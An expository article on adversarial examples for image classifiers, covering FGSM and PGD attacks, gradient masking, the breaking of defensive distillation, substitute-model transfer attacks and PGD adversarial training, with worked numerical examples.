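# Adversarial training and defences that hide a model's gradients from attackers

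## How attackers use a model's gradients, and what it means to hide them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the textbook case, an attacker makes a classifier mislabel a photograph by shifting its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Researchers described such inputs for neural networks in 2013, and proposals for defences soon followed. Attackers mostly find the change by computing the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to each pixel, and then moving each pixel in the direction that increases the error. A defence can change the model's answers near ordinary images, as adversarial training tries to do by training the model on altered inputs, or it can leave the answers alone and spoil the attacker's calculation. A standard attack fails in either case,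 so its failure does not show which kind of defence stopped it.

### From pixels to a loss

A neural network classifier receives an image as a list of numbers x, one for each pixel and colour, which most papers scale to run from 0 to 1. It computes a raw score for each class from x and its own adjustable numbers, the weights θ. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. If y is the right class, the usual loss is L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the classifier gives to y. The loss is near zero when p(y) is near 1, and it grows without limit as p(y) falls towards zero.

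Images on which two classes tie for the top score form the decision boundary between those classes. Cross it, and the prediction flips.

Training holds the images fixed, takes the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attack instead holds the weights fixed, takes the derivative with respect to the image, and adjusts the image to increase the loss. As the speaker said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model". The loss as a function of the image is called the loss surface, and the input gradient ∇ₓL points in the direction in which it rises most steeply. Each step in that direction lowers the probability the model assigns to the right class, and enough steps may carry the image across a decision boundary into another class.

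Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used only a linear model to explain why a tiny step can be enough. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of n pixel values and the weights have average size m. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by εmn. This effect grows with the number of pixel values, even though each one still changes by only ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a shift of 1/255 in each, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, moves the score by about 590m.

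### One step, or many

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as if it were linear and takes a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the full ε. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, this is the most damaging change the budget allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. At the same budget, a deeper "maxout" network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. People can still read these digits easily after a change as large as a quarter of the brightness range, because the originals are almost pure black and white. For small colour photographs, a common budget is 8/255.

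The loss surface of a deep network curves, and the gradient at x describes only the ground close to x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient before each one. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, a step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

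where α is the length of the step and Π returns the result to the nearest point within the budget. When the budget limits each pixel separately, Π simply clips any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. Attackers often start PGD from several random points inside the budget and keep the worst result. FGSM and PGD are both attempts at the same problem, to find the change within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible; Mądry and colleagues also built their training objective around that maximum.

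### What the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A robustness claim means little without a threat model, which states the attacks that the defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. For example, a malware author wants a detector to classify malware as benign, and gains nothing if it classifies benign software as malware.

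An attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make to an image, measured by some norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ. Real attackers aren't bound by these limits. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails within a small perturbation budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. However, a model that withstands every attack within that budget may still fail under realistic conditions.

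The norm also lets us define robustness precisely as the share of test images that no permitted change can push into error. Researchers usually can't compute this share for a deep network, because they would need the exact maximum of the loss around every image. Papers instead report robust accuracy, the share that the model still classifies correctly under a particular attack and budget. This figure is an upper bound on the true share, because a better attack might find more errors.

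A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, weights and defence. A black-box attacker either works from the model's outputs alone or makes adversarial examples on another model and hopes they also fool the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer attacks work surprisingly often. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, an undefended image classifier, using a close relative of FGSM with a budget of 16/256. Examples made on Inception v3 itself gave an error rate of 69.6%, compared with 43.8% for examples made on a different network, Inception v4.

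Defences should be tested against a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues base this on Kerckhoffs' principle in cryptography, that a system must stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. They allow a defender to keep a small secret if, like a key, it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by queries. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input qualify, provided the attacker knows their distribution.

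### A one-pixel classifier

An image with a single pixel is enough to show how a gradient can vanish while the weakness stays. Let the classifier give class 1 the probability

p = sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and let the true class be 1, the pixel x = 0.53 and the budget 0.05. The attacker can reach any value from 0.48 to 0.58. Whatever positive value k has, p passes through one half at x = 0.5, so the boundary is there, and every value from 0.48 up to 0.5 is an adversarial example.

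The loss is −log p, and its derivative with respect to x is −k(1 − p). At k = 10 the model gives p ≈ 0.574, and the gradient is about −10 × 0.426, or −4.3. The minus sign means the loss rises as x falls. FGSM lowers x by the whole budget, to 0.48, where p ≈ 0.45 and the prediction is wrong.

When k = 10,000, the raw score k(x − 0.5) is 300, and 1 − p is about e⁻³⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻¹³⁰. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient is also zero. FGSM adds ε times the sign of zero and returns the original pixel. PGD, started at x, never moves, however many steps it takes. Measured by either attack, the model appears perfectly robust at this point. Yet it classifies every possible pixel exactly as the k = 10 model does, and it is far more confident in its error at 0.48, where it gives the right class a probability of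 about 10⁻⁸⁷.

The attacker can get around this by differentiating the raw score instead of the loss. The score's derivative is k, here 10,000, at every x, so an attacker who lowers the score steps straight to 0.48, with the same model and the same budget. Attacks on real defences often begin with this kind of change. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen published defences, describes the usual procedure as building a better loss on which gradient descent can succeed, minimising it, and revising it after each failure.

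A defence that worked on the boundary would look quite different. If training shifted it from 0.5 to 0.47, every pixel value within the attacker's reach would get the right answer, and it would not matter how good the gradient was. (Images of the other class that lie just above 0.47 would pay for this.)

### Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, coined the term "gradient masking" for defences that construct a model which "does not have useful gradients". Their example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest stored example. Its output is constant within regions of the input space and jumps between them, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The classifier still has adversarial examples, and attackers had already found them using a smoothed version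 of it.

A useless gradient need not be zero. It can also be large and point the wrong way, and Tramèr and colleagues found networks that had learned such gradients during training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, set this learned kind aside and reserved the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from how someone designed the defence. They describe three ways in which it comes about:

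- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, because the defence contains a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from one run to the next, because the defence randomises the input or the network.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence runs a network over and over on its own output, so that the derivative shrinks or swells through a very long computation.

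Attackers get around shattered gradients by using a smooth approximation on the backward pass (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA), and around stochastic gradients by averaging over many random draws (expectation over transformation, or EOT). The word "obfuscated" doesn't imply intent to deceive, since a designer may add a step to clean up the image and break the gradient by accident.

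Gradient masking can be partial. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats it as a matter of degree and looks for metrics to compare its extent between networks. Bender, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, allow that a defence can both obfuscate its gradients and gain some real robustness. The one-pixel classifier is the extreme case, because masking accounts for all of its apparent robustness.

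### Removing adversarial examples, or making them hard to find

Mądry and colleagues write that earlier work on defence aimed to train models that have no adversarial examples, or at least none that an adversary can easily find. The first aim concerns only the model, but the second also depends on the adversary, so a model that meets it can stop doing so when somebody publishes a better search method, even if the model hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues similarly note that masking can defeat an attack based on optimisation without shrinking the set of harmful changes.

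Hiding can still help, because an adversarial example would do little harm to security if finding it took longer than any attacker could spend. Cryptography relies on this kind of difficulty, since anybody could in principle guess a cipher's key. But a good cipher has withstood every attack cryptanalysts could think of, and its designers can often say which hard problem an attacker would have to solve. A masked gradient disables only one method of search, and in the one-pixel case the attacker could do without that method by subtracting 0.05.

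### Why a substitute model gets round a hidden gradient

An attacker who cannot use the target's gradient can use another model's gradient instead. Papernot and colleagues assumed an attacker who sees only the label that the target returns for each query and has no access to its weights or training data.

1. Collect a small set of plausible inputs, for instance ten images of each digit, and ask the target to label them.
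2. Train a network of one's own, the substitute, on these labels.
3. From each image, take a step in the direction in which the substitute's output for that label changes fastest. Add the new points to the set, have the target label them, and train again.
4. After a few rounds, run FGSM on the substitute and send the results to the target.

The third step doubles the set each time, so 100 images become 800 after three rounds. It puts the queries where the substitute's output is changing, which helps to locate the target's boundaries. When the researchers queried with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn. The researchers tried the method on digit classifiers they had trained through commercial services. With 800 queries and ε = 0.3, a logistic-regression substitute produced examples that Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of the time and Google's misclassified 88.94% of the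 time.

A substitute works because training on the target's labels teaches it roughly where the target's boundaries lie, without reproducing the flatness or jumps that spoil the target's gradient. The k = 10 classifier is a perfect substitute for the k = 10,000 one because it has the same boundary and a visible slope. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so an imperfect substitute with its boundary at 0.45 would also lead the attacker to lower the input to 0.48. With thousands of pixels, the substitute's and target's signs must agree on enough of them. Papernot and colleagues compared these signs over the digit images. If the signs were independent, the chi-square statistic should have been near 729. It was 596 for pairs of random sign matrices and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes, with most of the agreement on the pixels in the middle, where the digit is. They offer this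 as an intuition, not a formal account of transfer.

In *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) concluded that a transfer attack can evade any defence that hinders the search for adversarial examples without correcting the model's wrong predictions. A particular attack may still fail if its substitute is a poor copy of the model. Later attacks adapt the substitute to harder targets. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) describes an attack that trains the substitute on randomly modified inputs and needs neither the model's parameters nor the defence's. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), a surrogate without gradient masking supplies the attack directions that the defended model hides.

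### One success refutes, many failures do not prove

In the black-box paper, the researchers also trained digit classifiers on FGSM examples and attacked them at ε = 0.3, both directly, with FGSM on the classifier itself, and through a substitute. When training had used ε = 0.15, the direct attack succeeded on 10.12% of images and the substitute attack on 38.54%, so the classifier's own gradient was hiding errors. When training had used ε = 0.3, the rates were 0.91% and 1.31%. The researchers concluded that robustness to larger changes does stop the black-box attack. But both of these rates come from single-step attacks, so they don't show how often a multi-step attack would have succeeded.

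Further failed attacks, however many, would not quite close that gap. A model is robust at x if every change within the budget leaves its prediction correct. One counterexample disproves robustness, but a failed attack has checked only the points it visited. Athalye and colleagues describe attacking and building defences as asymmetric, because an attacker needs one method that works and a defender must show that none does. Random trials are especially weak evidence. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million of them have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails one time in a billion. A mathematical proof can cover the whole budget at once, as it easily does for the one-pixel classifier with its boundary at 0.47, and some defences come with such proofs. For the rest, the only evidence is that attacks have failed, and its strength depends on how much effort went into those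 attacks.

An attack refutes a claim of robustness only if it stays within the threat model stated for the defence. A change that exceeds the budget or is measured in a different norm doesn't contradict the claim. A successful attack disproves the reported robustness figure but doesn't necessarily discredit the idea behind the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks* warns against reading its results as proof that the techniques it examined have no merit, and grants that some versions of them may make models more robust.

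## Defensive distillation and vanishing gradients

Distillation began as a way to shrink neural networks. An engineer trains a large network, records the probabilities it assigns to each class for every training image, and trains a smaller network to reproduce them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned the procedure into a defence by using two networks of the same size. On one dataset, the defence cut the success rate of a leading attack from about 96% to under 1%. Within a year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner made the attack work again by changing how it used the network's output.

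### The procedure

The method adds a number T, the temperature, to the softmax. If the network computes raw scores z₁, …, z_N for N classes, the probability of class i becomes

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Ordinary classifiers use T = 1. A higher temperature moves all the probabilities towards 1/N, while a lower one moves the top class towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class ranks first, because dividing every score by the same positive number preserves their order.

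The defender then works through four steps:

1. Train a first network on the correct labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on the training images at the same temperature and record its probabilities, the "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set T to 1 and put the second network into use.

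A soft label gives the second network more information than a class name does. A badly written 7 might have a soft label of 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", whereas its hard label is just "7". Papernot and colleagues argued that hard labels force a network into overconfident predictions, and that soft labels keep it from overfitting the training images. A network trained on soft labels should then behave more consistently on inputs near those images, although they acknowledged that they had not strictly proved this.

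### The case for robustness

They also argued that a higher temperature makes the network less sensitive to its input. The derivative of each softmax probability with respect to each pixel contains a factor of 1/T, so for fixed scores, raising the temperature makes the output respond less to the input, and an attacker should need a larger change to reach another class. Step 4 removes this factor, but their intuition was that the low sensitivity would remain because training had encoded it in the weights, which the reset doesn't change. They added that this needed further formal analysis.

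The researchers tested the defence with the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), an attack that uses derivatives to rank pixels by how much changing them would push the model towards a chosen wrong class, then changes the highest-ranked ones by a large amount. The attack could change at most 112 input values per image. The researchers took 100 images each from MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's small colour photographs, and tried to make the model misclassify each image as each of the nine wrong classes. At T = 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images by at most 1.37 percentage points.

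Distillation gave networks more protection at higher temperatures. At T = 1, attacks still succeeded 91% of the time on MNIST and 92.78% on CIFAR-10. The rates fell to 24.67% and 67% at T = 5, and to 1.34% and 18.23% at T = 20.

Two further measurements seemed to support the argument. The derivatives that the attack relies on had an average size below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 8 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without distillation, and for 7,908 with distillation at T = 100. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence of a smoother model. They also estimated robustness as the average share of input values that the attack had to change, which rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST. But the attack stopped after changing 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.3%, so this average is almost at the limit and may mostly reflect failed attempts.

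The paper predicted no arms race between attackers and defenders. It described existing attacks as "designed to be approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model" and said it was unclear how an attacker who knew about the distillation could exploit it. It acknowledged that other attacks, including FGSM, might still work.

### Where the gradient went

The sensitivity argument assumes that the scores z are fixed, but training can change them. The training loss depends on the scores only through z/T, so a network that would reach a certain loss with scores u at temperature 1 can reach the same loss at temperature T with scores Tu, by making the weights of its last layer T times larger. When the defender resets T to 1, the scores stay large and are no longer scaled down.

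Suppose that in an ordinary network the right class leads each of nine others by 6 points. The right class then gets a probability of 0.978, and each wrong class gets about 0.0024. A network trained at T = 100 needs a lead of 600 points to give the same probabilities. When T is then set to 1, that lead gives each wrong class a probability of about e⁻⁶⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁶¹, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

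The input gradient of the usual loss, −log p_y for the right class y, is

∇ₓL = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇ₓz_i − ∇ₓz_y)

Distillation makes the scores, and therefore each bracket, about 100 times larger. But the bracket is multiplied by a probability that has fallen from 0.0024 to 10⁻²⁶¹, so the computed gradient is zero. The one-pixel classifier saturated in the same way at k = 10,000, but here there are ten classes. The derivatives of the probabilities also vanish, and Papernot and colleagues had used those derivatives when they ran JSMA on distilled networks.

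Carlini and Wagner tested this explanation by adding up the absolute values of the scores for each image. The mean total rose 83-fold, from 5.8 for an undistilled network to 482 for one distilled at T = 100. The original paper, which presented rising confidence as a benefit, already contained a sign of saturation. At T = 20, its CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 81.39% and an average confidence of 81.06%, with every misclassified image counted as zero. Its correct answers therefore had an average probability of about 99.6%.

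Step 4 keeps the scores in the same order, so it changes no predictions and cannot remove any adversarial examples. It is also what makes the gradient vanish. Any real robustness from distillation therefore had to come from the training in the first three steps.

### Rescaling the scores

The simplest fix for an attacker is to divide the scores by T again before computing the gradient. This restores the network as it was during training, with the same decision boundaries as the deployed network and usable gradients. Carlini and Wagner (2016) did this with a modified JSMA in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*.

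Carlini and Wagner used the rescaled probabilities because JSMA's original form, which differentiates the scores themselves, gives all score changes equal importance, even when they have no effect on the prediction. If changing a pixel would add 10 points to the target class's score but 15 to that of a class with no chance of being predicted, the attack skips the pixel. Distillation magnifies such irrelevant differences along with everything else. Carlini and Wagner also simplified the rule for choosing pixels.

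On MNIST, the new attack made a network distilled at T = 100 assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average, under 5% of the image. Against an undistilled network, it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. The researchers noted that the comparison was not entirely fair, since they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. Still, it gives no sign that distillation made the network harder to attack.

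That same month, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that the defence also stopped FGSM. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, distillation at T = 100 reduced FGSM's success rate from 88.03% to below 1.5%. Saturation disables FGSM too, but it may not fully explain this result, because Carlini and Wagner later found that FGSM still failed, for reasons they could not explain, even after they divided the scores by T.

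The choice of loss may affect whether an attack gets past distillation. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* describes experiments from 2019 in which TGSM, a gradient-sign attack aimed at a chosen class, did so. When the network is nearly certain of class y, the gradient of −log p_t for a target class t is close to ∇ₓz_y − ∇ₓz_t, where z_y and z_t are the network's scores for the two classes, and it is not multiplied by a tiny probability. An attacker can therefore use this gradient on a saturated network if the program computes log p_t directly from the scores, but not if it first rounds p_t to zero.

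### A loss on the scores

The second repair avoids the softmax altogether. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest change δ that would move an image x into a target class t. For the ℓ2 norm, their attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

With κ = 0, f measures how far the target class's score is below the leading class's, and it reaches zero when the two scores are equal. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack searches for a value of c that gives the closest adversarial example. The substitution x + δ = ½(tanh w + 1) keeps every pixel between 0 and 1, so the attacker can optimise over w without constraints.

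Multiplying all the scores by 100 multiplies f and its gradient by 100. If the attacker then divides c by 100, the problem is the same as before, so the larger scores no longer protect the model.

Carlini and Wagner chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on undistilled networks, where attacks using the standard loss made larger changes to the image than attacks using the score-based one. They traced the difference to a milder form of the same saturation. The standard loss had an average slope of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search was about a million times too large near the end.

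They also developed two attacks based on the ℓ2 attack. The ℓ0 attack, which aims to change few pixels, runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixel that contributes least. The ℓ∞ attack penalises only changes above a threshold, which it lowers by 10% after each success. Against networks distilled at T = 100, all three attacks produced the target class every time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

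### How far the boundary had moved

A 100% success rate doesn't settle the matter by itself, because Carlini and Wagner counted any change that reached the target, however large. The distances are more informative. Their averages for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1, were:

| Size of change | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
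|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

On MNIST the distances grew by between an eighth and a quarter, and 19 pixels is still far below the 112 that the original test allowed. Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation had added "almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances grew by about 80%. But both were tiny before distillation, and the new ℓ∞ distance of 0.023 is still less than the common budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

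These figures are only upper limits on the distance to the boundary, and a longer distance could also mean that the attack searched less well on the distilled network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) provides a check that uses no gradients. Its Boundary Attack uses only the predicted class. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies and takes small random steps towards the original, keeping only those that leave the prediction wrong. FGSM failed on the distilled networks, but the Boundary Attack found adversarial examples on both datasets. The median ℓ2 change, converted from the squared distances in the paper, was about 8% larger with distillation on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10. Results from two very different attacks thus indicate that the boundary hardly moved on MNIST, and suggest a modest real gain on CIFAR-10.

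Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures (T) from 1 to 100. As in the original study, JSMA succeeded less often as T rose. But with the score-based attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05. Raising T had made JSMA fail more often without moving the boundary away from the images.

They also broke the defence by transferring adversarial images from an ordinary network to a distilled one. Raising κ produces images on which the target class leads by a wider margin, and these are more likely to fool another network. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, nearly all of the images transferred at κ = 20. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, the transfer rate reached 100% only at κ = 40, so distillation forced the attacker to use a higher κ but did not stop the attack. Papernot and colleagues had also evaded distillation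 with their substitute-model attack.

### Later versions

Nicolas Papernot, a co-inventor of defensive distillation, agreed that it masks gradients. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) says that it does so "accidentally", and that the success of transfer attacks suggests it flattens the model more than it corrects its classifications.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) proposed a version of the defence that keeps T at 1 throughout. It runs the first network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measures how much the scores vary. The second network then learns to put uncertain inputs into an extra "outlier" class. On MNIST its accuracy was 97.28%, compared with 98.41% for the undefended network. Attacks through a substitute did about as well as direct attacks, which suggests less masking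 than before. The optimisation attack still succeeded at a range of settings. Papernot and McDaniel called their evaluation preliminary.

High-temperature training has also returned as a standalone defence. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that networks trained this way were strongly robust to PGD. It attributes this to the attack's gradient becoming small and unclear in direction, and to the network having no single wrong class that it is especially likely to choose. The second effect could mean that the decision boundary is better placed, but saturation also produces small gradients. Rerunning the attack with a loss on the raw scores would help to distinguish a better boundary from saturation.

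## Multi-step adversarial training and the decision boundary

Adversarial training searches for inputs that the network gets wrong and adjusts the weights to correct those errors, repeating this throughout training. Distillation included no such search and left the decision boundary roughly where it was. The multi-step version of adversarial training dates from 2017. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was modest, but the result has held up against attackers who tried to disprove it.

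### A maximum inside a minimum

Mądry and colleagues wrote the defender's aim as a single formula:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over images x and their labels y. An attacker using FGSM or PGD tries to find the inner maximum with the weights θ held fixed. The defender solves the outer minimum by looking for weights for which even the worst permitted change δ does little harm. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, the right class keeps a probability above one half under every permitted change, so no attack within the budget can succeed on that image.

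Training uses PGD to estimate the inner maximum. One training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of training images and move each to a random point within its budget.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss at the points where PGD stopped, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
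4. Move the weights a short way against this gradient, discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

Since each batch faces an attack on the current weights, the network cannot get by with memorising a fixed collection of adversarial examples.

Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network in this way. It correctly classified 87.3% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. With ordinary training, the same network scored 95.2% and 3.5%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked the defence in 2018 with a budget of 0.031, and its accuracy was 47%, slightly higher than Mądry and colleagues had claimed.

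### Danskin's theorem

Step 3 treats the altered images as if they were fixed, although a different set of weights would have led PGD to different images. Mądry and colleagues justified this with a theorem of Danskin's from optimisation theory. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss at one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all permitted δ. If the permitted set is closed and bounded, and g has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, then the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is

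φ′(θ; h) = max over all maximisers δ* of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

When there is only one maximiser, the gradient of φ is the gradient of the loss at that point. A small change in the weights shifts the worst point a little, but the shift has no first-order effect on the maximum, so the defender need not differentiate through the attack.

Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. Their ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, put kinks in the loss, and PGD finds local maxima that need not be the highest. Mądry and colleagues replied that training almost never lands exactly on a kink, and argued that the theorem still applies within a smaller region where the local maximum is the highest point, so the update makes progress against that example. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) treats the second problem as more serious,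 warning that the weight update can be misleading if PGD stops well short of the maximum.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that even when the attack is perfect, stepping against the gradient at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss. This can happen when adversarial examples tie for the highest loss. Suppose two do, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−0.5, 1). A small step of length η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by η but raises the second by 0.5η, so the maximum of the two goes up. Mądry and colleagues had derived a corollary that ruled this out, but their proof shows only that moving along the gradient raises the maximum, which does not imply that moving against it lowers the maximum.

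Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected direction that gave faster early gains on CIFAR-10. But ordinary PGD training worked better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and they concede that current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training is therefore mostly empirical. In the original experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training, and the resulting networks resisted attacks that had not been used to train them.

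### A hundred thousand starting points

Those experiments would mean little if PGD routinely missed points with much higher loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues took a handful of test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers, and were far lower on adversarially trained networks than on ordinary ones.

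The runs reached many separate peaks of about the same height. The distances between these peaks were close to those between random points in the perturbation budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher peak, and therefore that a network robust to PGD is robust to any such attacker. They granted that an isolated higher peak could exist.

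This test would have detected the problem in the one-pixel classifier with k = 10,000. A fifth of random starts would land between 0.48 and 0.50, where PGD finds a loss of 200, while most of the others would give a loss of zero. But in an image with 3,072 values, random starts may never land in a small region of error, so tightly clustered losses are weaker evidence there.

Transfer attacks help check whether a defended network's gradient is misleading, because they do not rely on that gradient. Seven-step PGD on the CIFAR-10 network itself left 50.0% accuracy. Examples made on an independently trained copy left 64.2%, and examples made on an ordinarily trained network left 86.0%. If the network's own gradient had been misleading, the transferred examples would have lowered accuracy more than the direct attack, but they lowered it less.

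### Why a failed attack can have a good gradient

A linear classifier shows how an attack can fail with nothing hidden. Let the score be w · x + b, with a positive score meaning the right class, and let m be its value at the image, called the margin. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model, a budget of ε lets the attacker lower the score by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attacker reaches the boundary when this drop equals m, so the distance to the boundary in the max norm is

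m / ‖w‖₁

Suppose the score is m = 2 and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. If ‖w‖₁ = 100, the boundary is 0.02 away, which is within the budget. FGSM lowers the score by 3.14, to −1.14, so the prediction becomes wrong. If ‖w‖₁ = 50, the boundary is 0.04 away, which is outside the budget. FGSM lowers the score by 1.57, to 0.43, so the prediction stays correct.

The gradient of the score is w in both cases, and its signs give the attacker the best possible step. The second attack fails because no adversarial example exists within the budget. If the budget increases to 0.041, the same gradient produces one, whereas FGSM on the saturated one-pixel classifier returns the original pixel at any budget.

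The formula also explains why distillation failed. Distillation raised the margin m and the slope ‖w‖₁ together, so their ratio did not change. A defender can increase the distance to the decision boundary only by reducing the slope relative to the margin.

For a linear score, that means reducing the weight on pixels that contribute little to the margin. This may help to explain a 2018 finding about deep networks by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. When displayed as a picture, the input gradients of an ordinarily trained network look like noise, while those of an adversarially trained network pick out edges and other visible features of the object. An attacker can see from such a gradient which parts of the image to alter, but altering them by 8/255 is often not enough to change the network's classification.

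### A flatter loss surface

Adversarial training makes deep networks more linear around the images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, took a network already trained on CIFAR-10 and trained it on adversarial examples for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data. In cross-sections of the input space, the decision boundary was then further from the image and less sharply bent. They also measured the curvature of the loss, or how fast the input gradient changes from point to point, at 100 test images. It had dropped strongly.

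A flatter loss surface helps the attacker in one respect, since a single gradient now describes most of the region within the budget. At 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After the extra training, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it "somewhat paradoxical" that the network is more robust, yet simple attacks on it do almost as well as elaborate ones. Because the surface is so close to linear, an attacker can raise the loss by at most about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, so a lower loss under attack also means a smaller input gradient.

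They then worked out how curvature affects the distance to the boundary, on the assumption that the loss is locally quadratic. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, g the input gradient and ν the largest curvature. The distance in the ℓ2 norm is at least

(‖g‖/ν) · ( √(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1 )

As ν tends to zero, the bound becomes c/‖g‖, the linear formula in another norm. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the guaranteed distance is 1 on a flat surface but 0.5 when ν = 4, because the loss gets steeper with distance from the input. The bound also grows as the gradient shrinks, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn against reading too much into that, since masking can also make gradients small.

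### Is the flatness what makes it robust?

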